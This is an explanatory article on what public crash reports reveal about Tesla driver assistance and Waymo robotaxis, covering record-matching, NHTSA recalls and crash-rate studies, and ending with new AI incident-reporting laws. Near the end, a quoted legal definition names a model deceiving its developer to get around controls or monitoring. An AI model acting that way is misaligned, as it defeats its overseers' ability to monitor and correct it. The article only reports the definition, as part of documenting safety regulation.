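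It helps to distinguish three claims when reading their results: that the system was engaged, that the same type of crash keeps happening, and that the system caused the crash. The public files on Tesla's driver-assistance crashes rarely support more than the first claim.

### The Washington Post's count

In June 2023, the Post found 736 Tesla crashes since 2019 in NHTSA's data, at least 17 of them fatal, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Tesla Autopilot Behind More Crashes*. Eleven of the fatal crashes happened after May 2022. The Post also looked for features the fatal crashes shared, and found that four involved a motorcycle and one an emergency vehicle.

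CarAdvice's *Tesla’s semi-autonomous driving tech killed 11 people in the US* counted 916 NHTSA reports from July 2021 to mid-April 2023, 754 of them from Tesla. The Post counted only 807, although its period began in 2019. Most of the gap is in other companies' reports. CarAdvice counted 108 from Honda, while the Post's second-highest count, after Tesla's, was 23 from Subaru. The Post may have excluded repeat reports, or reports in which the company had not confirmed that the system was on. Tesla's share is 91% in the Post's count and 82% in CarAdvice's.

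The Post's most striking result was the increase in crashes. *More Tesla Crashes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the quarter with the most crashes roughly coincided with Tesla's decision in November 2022 to open FSD to everyone who had bought it, about 400,000 drivers. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, considered the wider release a likely cause, according to George Mason University's *Washington Post quotes Missy Cummings on Tesla's Autopilot* (2023). But Tesla redacts the software version, so outsiders could not count the crashes that happened under FSD. They also lacked mileage data, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Post that people might simply be driving many more miles on Autopilot.

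Cummings also said that Tesla was having more severe crashes "than people in a normal data set". The Order's files are a poor basis for that comparison because they leave out minor Level 2 crashes.

NHTSA's own review gives an idea of how many reported crashes have little to do with the software. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarizes its investigation of Autopilot, which included 510 Tesla incidents reported under the Order between August 2022 and August 2023. Investigators had the full narratives, and for some crashes they also had video and vehicle logs. They set aside 197 of the 510 (39%):

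| Reason for setting the crash aside | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle was at fault | 82 | 4 |
| Investigators could not tell what happened | 65 | 1 |
| Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged | 50 | 4 |

Only 14 of the 510 crashes were fatal, so NHTSA set aside nearly two-thirds of them. The Post's 17 fatal crashes come from a different period and may have a different mix. Still, a count of deaths with Autopilot engaged probably includes several that Autopilot did not cause.

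### The Wall Street Journal's police records

In 2024, The Wall Street Journal tried to recover what Tesla had redacted. It collected crash reports from individual states and matched them with Tesla's reports to NHTSA. It reconstructed 222 crashes from more than 1,000 federal reports. In 44 of them, a Tesla on Autopilot had veered suddenly, and in 31 it had failed to stop or yield for an obstacle. The failures to stop or yield accounted for the most serious injuries and deaths.

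This is good evidence that certain types of crash recur, because a police report usually describes how the crash happened. The percentages are less reliable, because the 222 crashes are only those the Journal could match, which depends on which states release their records and how thorough the police were. Veering crashes made up 20% of this group, but their share of all Tesla's reports could be quite different.

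NHTSA's review covered 956 crashes, including the 510 above, and found similar patterns. NHTSA could also explain some of the veering. In 145 crashes, the car lost traction, for example on a wet road. In another 111, the driver seemed to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. A police officer might describe both as a car leaving its lane, but they would need different fixes.

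The Journal's best evidence about causes came from outside the Order. It obtained video and partial data from a 2021 crash in Fontana, California, in which a Model 3 hit an overturned truck and the driver died. Experts who examined the material suggested that Tesla had not trained the software on pictures of overturned double trailers. Tesla replied that the car had warned the driver 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had started braking before the impact.

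An anonymous hacker gave the Journal raw data from another 2021 crash, near Los Angeles. One of the car's cameras detected a crashed pickup truck in the road but another did not, and the car hit the truck at full speed. The Journal could identify a plausible mechanism from these data, but only for one crash.

### Electrek's matches

Electrek matches redacted reports of fatal crashes to local news stories. Tesla's reports still show the city, month, vehicle and time of the crash, which is given in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Lambert converts the time to local time, compares it with the time police gave, checks the other details, and then makes sure no other crash that month fits. By October 15, 2026, Electrek had listed nine matches, and Hill and Parkinson reported three more in November. Local coverage of the first nine had not mentioned Autopilot or FSD.

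Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* covers a crash in New Jersey and shows how a match works:

| Field | Tesla's report | Police and local news |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 22:54 UTC, or 6:54 p.m. local time | About 6:57 p.m. |
| Date | July 2025 | Sunday, July 6, 2025 |
| Place | Buena Vista Township | Route 671 and Chestnut Avenue, Buena Vista Township |
| Vehicle | 2019 Tesla Model 3 | Tesla Model 3 |
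| Outcome | A death | The driver of a Honda Civic died |
| Driver assistance | "Verified Engaged" | Not mentioned |

New Jersey is four hours behind UTC in July, so the UTC time converts to 6:54 p.m. The police time, 6:57 p.m., is when troopers got the call, so a three-minute gap is expected. An unrelated crash at a random time of day would have about a 1 in 240 chance of falling within three minutes of the police time (6 minutes out of 1,440). The township, the model and the death also match, so it is hard to doubt that both records describe the same crash.

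Other matches are weaker. In Moraine, Ohio, a motorcyclist died in a collision with what every local outlet called "a sedan". Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla’s own data confirms* matched the crash to a report about a Model X, which is an SUV. Both accounts describe a fatal motorcycle crash in the same city and month, at times six minutes apart. Electrek treats "sedan" as a mistake in the early reports. That is probably right, but no news story confirmed that a Tesla was there.

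A false match could arise in several ways:

- A large city may have several fatal crashes in a month. If the one in Tesla's report never made the news, a different crash could appear to be the only candidate.
- An error over daylight saving time moves the crash by an hour.
- The Moraine crash happened at about 8:09 p.m. on July 23, which was already July 24 in UTC. A similar crash on July 31 could end up under August if the company took the month from the UTC date.
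- The comparison of times may be too loose. For a crash near Pattonsburg, Missouri, Electrek compared Tesla's time, about 3 p.m., with when troopers were working at the scene. If that allows a two-hour window, an unrelated crash would pass the test one time in twelve.

A match is stronger when more details agree. Maryland State Police reported that a Tesla turning left in Upper Marlboro at about 12:45 a.m. on July 12, 2026 failed to yield to a motorcycle, and three people died. Tesla's report also shows a left turn, at 20 mph (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). A police report that includes the VIN would make the match stronger still, because NHTSA publishes all but the last six characters.

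The method has also passed a small test. Electrek saw news reports of a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, and pointed out that it was missing from the federal data. The crash appeared in NHTSA's next release, which listed driver assistance as engaged.

### What a match leaves open

In Buena Vista, the match shows that driver assistance was engaged when a man died. Electrek thinks FSD was probably on, because basic Autopilot does not respond to stop signs. But drivers can use basic Autopilot on roads with stop signs, even though it ignores them. Tesla's report gives a speed of 4 mph before the crash, which could mean that the car rolled past the sign. That seems too slow for a fatal impact that deployed the Tesla's air bags, so it may not be the speed at impact. Electrek acknowledges that it doesn't know whether the system caused the crash.

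Two of the matches look alike, and both raise the earlier question of why a Tesla was stationary in a live lane. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* describes a 2020 Model 3 that was stopped in a lane of Interstate 4 in Florida when a truck hit it. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, describes another stationary 2020 Model 3, which a pickup truck hit from behind in Arizona less than four weeks later. Electrek suspects that the system braked for no reason, but also considers a medical emergency possible in the Florida case.

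Two crashes are a good reason to search for more. Anyone can filter the public files for Teslas that were stationary on a highway when another vehicle hit them, but this would also find cars waiting in ordinary traffic jams. The narratives that could distinguish those cases are redacted.

A crash in Texas shows why "engaged" is weak evidence of cause. According to NTSB, the driver engaged FSD, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car reached more than 70 mph near a street with a 30 mph limit, and a person inside a house died. The crash meets the Order's definition of "engaged", but the recorded data point to the driver's use of the accelerator as the cause.

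Police files sometimes contain the answer missing from the federal file. NPR (2025) obtained parts of a Washington State investigation into a motorcyclist's death through a public records request. The driver had switched on FSD about two minutes before the crash, and the car had not detected his hands on the wheel for more than a minute. He told police his phone had distracted him. Electrek has made similar requests for many of its matches.

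### Four failures that led to federal action

In the following cases, NHTSA or the company had enough evidence for a recall or a formal investigation. The last column is based only on the public Order files.

| Case | What first revealed it | What NHTSA had that the public lacked | Could an outsider have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot and driver attention (recall, December 2023) | Crashes into emergency vehicles, mostly before the Order | Video, vehicle logs, full narratives | The front-end crashes in part, but not the inattention |
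| Tesla FSD in poor visibility (investigation upgraded, March 2026) | Four Order reports | Full narratives, FSD versions, visibility alerts | Very unlikely |
| Waymo and gates or chains (recall, May 2025) | Order reports of collisions, along with other incidents | Waymo's explanations and its data on relative risk | Yes, from the narratives |
| Waymo and stopped school buses (recall, December 2025) | A media report, then video from school buses | Waymo's answers to NHTSA's questions | No, because passing a bus is not a crash |

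### Autopilot and driver attention

NHTSA knew about this problem before the Order. Fortune (2021) reported that the agency had sent teams to 31 crashes involving driver assistance since June 2016, 25 of which involved Autopilot. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation after a series of crashes since 2018 in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes.

Reports under the Order then added many more cases. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it counted 467 relevant crashes. Of these, 421 appeared in Order reports or the media, and only 12 in owner complaints. Some crashes had more than one source.

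The reports gave NHTSA a list of crashes, but the agency needed other evidence to show what the drivers were doing. In 211 of the 956 crashes it reviewed, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. For 109 of these, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. Vehicle data from 135 crashes showed that 82% of the drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

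These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention, so NHTSA concluded that the requirements were too weak. It also questioned other carmakers and found Tesla unusual in combining weak checks on the driver with a system usable in many situations. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot.

NHTSA reached this conclusion from the circumstances of each crash, without a reliable crash rate. Tesla's telematics mostly detect crashes in which an air bag or a similar device fires, and air bags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

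An outsider could have used the public files to count the crashes that damaged the front of the car, and might have noticed that many were severe. The Journal learned more from police records. But the public files don't show how long a hazard was visible or when the driver braked, which was the evidence that connected the crashes to a weakness in the design.

### FSD in poor visibility

This case is the clearest example of the Order working as an early warning. Tesla had filed more than 1,000 reports by 2024, and NHTSA opened an investigation because of four of them. One of those four crashes killed a pedestrian.

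Outsiders could not easily have made the same connection. Tesla had redacted the narratives and versions, so the public could not tell which cars were using FSD. A crash in low sun might also look like any other crash in clear weather. Anyone can now look up those four crashes, but only because NHTSA found the pattern and then published the report numbers.

The investigators then asked for almost everything that an outside analyst would want. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) told Tesla to provide:

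- monthly mileage since 2016, separated by driving mode
- the FSD version in each crash
- the number of visibility alerts during the drive, and the time between the last one and the crash
- video and vehicle logs

By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes and planned to examine six more. In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect that glare or something in the air was impairing its cameras, or it warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It had not yet concluded that FSD has a safety defect.

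NHTSA can also act on a single report. In January 2026, it opened an investigation after one Order report that a Waymo robotaxi had hit a child near a school (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). One crash cannot show that a failure is systematic, but NHTSA can ask the company whether there have been others.

### Waymo and gates or chains

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo after 22 reports of unexpected driving, including 17 collisions, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*. Some of the cars had hit gates, chains or parked vehicles. Waymo had reported collisions under the Order, which did not cover incidents without a collision, such as driving on the wrong side of the road.

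Waymo later told NHTSA about nine more collisions with barriers that happened between February and December 2024. It recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, and Sriram reported that Waymo knew of 16 such collisions since 2022, none of which had injured anyone. The recall was largely a formality because, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), improved software had reached the whole fleet by December 26, 2024.

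An outsider had a good chance of finding this failure, because Waymo's narratives are readable and companies at the time had to report even minor ADS crashes. Searching for "gate" and "chain" would probably have found most of the collisions. Judging by the numbers, about seven appear to have happened before the nine that Waymo added, enough for someone looking for them to notice.

The search results would need careful reading, though. *Report 30270-12044* on Platform Aeronaut, a website that republishes the Order's reports, describes a Waymo that was stationary at the curb in Tempe, Arizona, when a gate began to swing. That is a different problem from driving into a closed gate. In June 2025, six months after the improved software reached the fleet, another Waymo drove through an open gateway in Chandler, Arizona, and the bottom of the car hit the raised gate track, according to Platform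 Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11174*. An outsider can therefore keep checking for similar collisions after a recall and judge from the narratives whether the same fault is involved.

### Waymo and school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Waymo's cars do so. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* attributes the investigation to six cases reported by Atlanta's public schools. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) cites a media report of a single incident.

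The pattern came from the school district in Austin, Texas, which documented the violations using bus cameras that record vehicles passing illegally. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited the district's list of 19 incidents when she asked Waymo whether it had fixed the software and planned a recall. On December 10, 2025, Waymo told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles, according to NTSB.

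Even complete files under the Order could not have revealed this failure, because the cars passed the buses without hitting anyone. NHTSA could demand Waymo's internal data, but the school district had a record that neither Waymo nor NHTSA controlled.

The district could also use that record to check whether Waymo's fix worked. Waymo said it had repaired the affected vehicles by November 17. By late January 2026, the district had documented 23 violations, and Education Week (2026) reported that violations had continued after the December recall. NTSB then opened an investigation, which includes incidents on January 12 and 14.

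## What have researchers been able to show?

Journalists and NHTSA searched the Order's files for particular failures. Most researchers have instead asked whether automated vehicles crash less often per mile than human drivers. They have a fairly solid answer for Waymo, rough answers for Cruise and Zoox, and no independent answer for driver assistance.

### The IIHS study

In July 2026, IIHS released the most careful answer so far from outside the industry. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 ADS records from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging updates and duplicates left 977 incidents. The authors then read the narratives and removed 239 incidents, about a quarter, for one or more of these reasons:

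- the automation was not driving (107)
- the incident was not on a public road (88)
- it was not really a crash, such as a parking gate arm hitting the car (76)

Two more narratives were too incomplete to use, which left 736 crashes.

Those 736 were still not comparable with human crashes, because robotaxi companies have to report nearly every crash, while more than half of all US crashes go unreported to the police, including about a third of those with injuries. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that drivers in fender-benders often don't report them because they want to protect their insurance rates.

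The authors therefore asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They always answered yes if an air bag deployed, but usually no if someone complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three authors had to agree on each answer, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

Researchers judged whether each crash was police-reportable, answering "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. They counted every "maybe" as a "yes", for a total of 159 police-reportable crashes (22%). As a check, they looked at whether the coded fields mentioned police involvement, which they did for 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest. The researchers took this as a sign that they had probably counted too many crashes, which would make robotaxis look worse.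 But these percentages imply that the police were involved in about 180 crashes, slightly more than the 159 counted, so the check shows that the coding was consistent but doesn't show that it overcounted.

Waymo cars with no human driver had 64 of the 159 crashes, over about 50 million miles. The human comparison uses police-reported crashes and federal mileage estimates from the same urban areas, excluding freeways because Waymo did not yet drive on them without a human driver. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (rate ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

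The results varied by city. The intervals below come from applying the earlier rate-ratio formula to the published counts.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | Interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 0.17 to 0.34 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 0.44 to 0.96 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 0.13 to 0.64 |
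| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | 0.26 to 4.1 |

We can learn almost nothing from two crashes in Austin. The reduction in San Francisco may look small partly because the human data also cover Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, used San Francisco County alone and got a human rate of 5.86. Waymo's 1.56 would be 73% lower than that. Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, but their human rate comes from public records.

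### How much depends on the authors' judgment?

The coding was subjective and strongly affects the result. Of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample, the authors classified 25 as "yes", 39 as "maybe" and 308 as "no". Counting only the 25 would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human rate. Counting all 372 would make it 83% higher, but that would compare all Waymo crashes, however minor, with only the police-reported human crashes.

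The direction of the result is much more secure. Waymo would only match human drivers if about 139 of those 308 crashes (45%) had been rejected by mistake, which seems very unlikely.

The types of crash also help to answer an earlier worry, that a robotaxi might brake so abruptly that other cars hit it. Other cars hit a Waymo from behind in 13 two-vehicle crashes, a rate 40% below that of human drivers. The interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.35 to 1.03, so this doesn't prove a reduction, but it is some evidence that Waymos aren't hit from behind more often. Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead only twice, 91% below the human rate. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly higher than the human rate, but there were only three such crashes.

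Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, partly because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside.

Teoh and colleagues concluded that coding narratives by hand is "unsustainable" as fleets grow. They pointed to another team's data, which covered only six more months but contained nearly 50% more incidents. Nearly all the narratives also had some redactions. Jang's language model can process narratives faster than people can, but it made mistakes that favored the companies. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

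### Why only Waymo?

The IIHS sample included 50 police-reportable crashes from Cruise, 10 from Zoox and 10 from other companies. These companies had published little or no mileage, so their crash rates could not be calculated. Cruise's 41 driverless crashes would mean a crash rate below the human average if its cars had driven 20 million miles, but twice the average if they had driven 5 million. Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so the rate for its 25 police-reportable crashes under human supervision cannot be calculated either.

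Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Its public data page compares those miles with human driving on surface streets:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
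| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row implies about 3 Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small count, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Waymo gives no separate result for fatal crashes, saying it has driven too few miles. At the human rate in the IIHS data, drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage, so only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance.

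These results follow the method of Waymo's published studies. The first, by Kusano and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles and found a police-reported crash rate 55% lower than that of human drivers. A follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. Intersection crashes between vehicles showed the largest reduction, with 96% fewer injury-causing crashes (interval 87% to 99%). None of the types showed a statistically significant increase.

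### Can outsiders reproduce Waymo's results?

To a large extent, yes. Waymo provides four data files:

- miles driven in each city
- a list of crashes, with their report numbers in the Order's files and the outcomes Waymo assigned to them
- crash counts and human benchmarks by city, outcome and crash type
- human crashes, human mileage and Waymo mileage for small areas within each city

A researcher can look up each report in NHTSA's files, check how Waymo classified it, and recalculate the rates. The crash list includes the day and location of each crash, which NHTSA withholds. With the last file, a researcher can also redo the adjustment for Waymo driving more in parts of a city where crashes are more common.

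That makes it possible to test Waymo's choices. For example, Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The correction is reasonable, but Waymo acknowledges that the 32% is a national estimate and may not fit the cities where it operates.

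Other parts depend on trusting the company. The most important is mileage, the denominator of the crash rate, which Teoh and colleagues also took from Waymo. Their data on human drivers and their reading of the narratives are independent. An error in the mileage would have to be very large to reverse the result, because 64 crashes would match the human rate only if Waymo's cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. A smaller error would matter more to someone comparing two cities or two software versions.

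Outsiders also depend on Waymo for the narratives and for evidence that only Waymo holds. Waymo reviews video to find air bags that deployed in a third vehicle. It uses its own sensor data to estimate how much each collision changed a vehicle's speed, and puts the change at less than 1 mph in 41% of collisions. For serious injuries, it requests the police report and marks the outcome as unknown if it cannot get it in time. Waymo says it is very unlikely to have missed a crash with an injury or an air bag deployment. NHTSA can investigate if it suspects otherwise, but an outsider has no list of Waymo's crashes to compare with Waymo's reports.

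### How Cummings reached the opposite conclusion

Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, also used the Order's data and published mileage. In a 2024 study of California crashes from 2021 and 2022, she concluded that Waymo's crash rate was about four times the human rate.

Kusano and colleagues objected that she had compared two different things. Her Waymo figure included every reportable contact, however minor, while her human figure included only crashes that reached the police. She had also mixed driverless cars with cars that had a test driver at the wheel, and used a national human rate for driving in California. Their figures for San Francisco show how much each choice matters:

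| Waymo crashes | Human crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported | Police-reported, national | 16.5 | 4.10 | 4.0 |
| All reported | Police-reported, San Francisco | 16.5 | 5.86 | 2.8 |
| Police-reported | Police-reported, San Francisco | 1.7 | 5.86 | 0.29 |

Most of the change comes from counting the same kind of crash on both sides of the comparison. The correction is right to do this, and IIHS, which does not make robotaxis, built its whole study around the same problem. But the last row is based on only three Waymo crashes, and its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.95.

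Researchers have not settled whether Waymo has fewer crashes of every severity. Kusano and colleagues compared its rate of minor crashes in San Francisco with two human benchmarks. Waymo's rate was 57% higher than the first, which combined police records with an estimate of unreported crashes, though the interval just included no difference. It was 70% lower than the second, which came from ride-hail cars fitted with recording equipment. But those recordings probably counted some curb strikes that did no damage, which would inflate the human rate. The researchers said they could not draw a firm conclusion about minor crashes.

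Cummings published more estimates in 2025. According to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), she estimated crashes per million miles at about 10 for Waymo, up to 30 for Cruise, up to 40 for Zoox, nearly 14 for human ride-hail drivers, and 2.24 for average human drivers.

The last figure may contain a mismatch that Waymo describes on its data page. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company's rate is like the per-driver rate, because the company divides its own crashed cars by its own miles. To be comparable, the human rate must also count crashed vehicles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the national rate of 4.10 crashed vehicles per million miles equals about 2.3 crashes per million miles,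 close to Cummings's 2.24. If her figure counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles, it makes human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they should in this comparison.

Land Line reports that Cummings considered the rates statistically unsound and turned to the causes of the crashes. In nearly half of more than 200 crashes, another vehicle had hit the robotaxi from behind, about twice the share for human drivers. She attributed many of these to "phantom braking", in which the car brakes for something that is not there. This does not contradict the IIHS result, because it concerns the mix of crashes and not the rate per mile. Her data also included Cruise, Zoox and many minor bumps. NHTSA was investigating Zoox for sudden braking at the time, so this part of her work is more useful than the rates for finding systematic failures.

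A similar dispute arose in New York in 2026. A report from Hunter College and Open Plans, an advocacy group, put Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, one incident made up a third of the statistical case. That implies three crashes, which are too few to show that Waymo is more dangerous. Even if the ride-hail drivers' rate is exactly right, the interval around the 1.5 ratio runs from about 0.5 to 4.7.

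### The RAVE checklist

To prevent such disputes, a group of researchers met in Washington, D.C. in January 2024 and drew up rules for comparing automated and human driving. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out 15 recommendations. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, where "retrospective" means that the studies it covers look at crashes that have already happened rather than predict future ones.

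Five recommendations concern validity. Researchers should make the crash and mileage data comparable for automated vehicles and human drivers, prefer outcomes they can measure directly, transform the data where those outcomes are not enough, and quantify uncertainty. If some bias remains, they should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the automated vehicle look worse. Teoh and colleagues took the second approach when they counted each "maybe" as a police-reportable crash.

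Another five concern transparency. Researchers should cite their data, describe its composition and the vehicles' operating conditions, state the study's limitations, and explain each step clearly enough for someone with the same data to repeat it.

The last five recommendations concern interpretation. Researchers should build on earlier work, ask a specific question and draw only conclusions that the design supports. They should not assume that a reduction in minor crashes means a similar reduction in severe ones, because the causes often differ. They should report crashes per mile, not miles per crash, because equal gains in miles per crash can reflect different reductions in the crash rate. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the rate, while going from 750,000 to 1 million reduces it by only a quarter.

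The group included employees of Waymo and Cruise, researchers from insurers and universities, and two of the IIHS study's three authors. Companies therefore helped write the rules for judging their own safety, although the advice to err against the automated vehicle works against their interest. A more serious limitation is that the checklist can't supply missing data or verify a company's mileage.

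### A comparison with mixed data

In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) used much broader data but no mileage data. They combined California's crash reports with the Order's files to get 1,099 ADS crashes and 1,001 Level 2 crashes, which they compared with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In the main analysis, they matched ADS crashes with similar crashes of human-driven vehicles and estimated which conditions were more typical of each group.

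Researchers reported that, compared with human crashes, ADS crashes had higher odds of occurring at dawn or dusk (odds ratio 5.25) and during turns (1.98), and lower odds of occurring in rain (0.335). Because every vehicle in the data had crashed, these ratios compare the circumstances of crashes, not the risk of having one.

The dusk odds ratio of 5.25 is also far larger than the raw data can account for. Dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5% of all automated and Level 2 crashes combined, compared with 4.9% of crashes of human-driven vehicles. Even if all of those automated and Level 2 crashes at dawn and dusk were ADS crashes, the unadjusted odds ratio would be only about 1.4. Most of the 5.25 must therefore come from the matching and the statistical model. It is a reason to investigate low light, but weak evidence of a fault.

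Mixing data from automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 systems can also make automated vehicles appear to struggle in the rain. Rain accounted for 11% of the combined crashes but 5% of human crashes. The Level 2 share was about 14 percentage points higher than the ADS share, which works out at roughly 18% for Level 2 and 4.5% for ADS. The ADS share was therefore close to the human one.

The ADS group also included crashes in which a person was driving. The ADS was off in 72% of the 67 crashes where an ADS vehicle rear-ended a human-driven one, and it was on in only 64% of the crashes where a human-driven car rear-ended an ADS vehicle. The study can therefore suggest conditions to examine, but not how safely the software drives. For turns across another vehicle's path, Jang's comparison of driverless crashes found the opposite of this study's result.

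### Beyond Waymo's average

There is strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars have had fewer injury crashes, and fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, than average human drivers on surface streets in the cities studied. That average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the studies do not show that Waymo's cars crash less often than a careful driver. The studies also do not cover freeways or cities where Waymo has only just begun to operate.

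A low overall crash rate can hide a systematic failure. During the period IIHS studied, Waymo's cars were driving into gates and chains, yet their overall crash rate was still 68% below human drivers'. Most of those collisions were probably too minor for a police report, so counting only police-reportable crashes, which makes the comparison fair, would also remove much of the evidence of the fault. Waymo's public results also combine all its software releases, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group.

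For other robotaxi companies, the best outside estimates come from California, where regulators collect some mileage data. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that driverless Cruise cars in San Francisco crashed much more often per mile than human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's rate was 14.1 crashes per million miles, 9% below the human rate of 15.5, but it was based on only about 14 crashes in just under a million miles. Researchers cannot use these early figures to judge how Zoox's or Tesla's robotaxis perform now. The Waymo results do not apply to those companies either, because their software and operating conditions differ.

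According to Goodall, the only national US crash rates for Level 2 driver assistance in 2024 came from Tesla's own safety reports. Tesla used to publish two rates for driving without Autopilot, one with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking in use and one without. Its 2023 revision merged the two. In 8 of the 11 quarters Goodall could compare, the merged rate was higher than both old rates, although an average of the same data would fall between them.

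For the first quarter of 2020, Tesla originally reported 44.1 crashes per 100 million miles driven without Autopilot but with active safety features, and 64.1 without either. The merged rate was 61.3, which would mean that about 86% of those miles were driven without the features, although automatic braking is on by default. Autopilot's rate of 20.6 is 66% lower than the merged rate, but only 53% lower than the rate with active safety features. Neither figure accounts for drivers then using Autopilot almost entirely on freeways. Goodall suggested several possible explanations for the merged rates, including missing data, but could not test them.

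## What do the new AI incident laws let outsiders see?

Researchers could study Waymo because NHTSA publishes a row for every crash report and Waymo publishes its mileage. The new AI incident laws don't create a comparable file. Developers report to a government office, and in California and Illinois the public can expect at most an annual summary without company names. The EU's AI Act doesn't require the authorities to publish reports.

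In July 2025, only China and the EU mandated incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three US states have since adopted their own mandates. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York settled the final text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and Illinois adopted its mandate in July 2026.

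There is no federal equivalent. In September 2026, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted that the US still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state rules for the most advanced models, and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* warns that some state laws may be challenged under a presidential executive order.

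### What companies must report

All three states regulate developers of "frontier models". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The three states also share one definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

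- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior

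A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The EU's AI Act creates two incident-reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how providers can comply with Article 55.

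An EU "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following, as DLA Piper (2025) summarizes the Act:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

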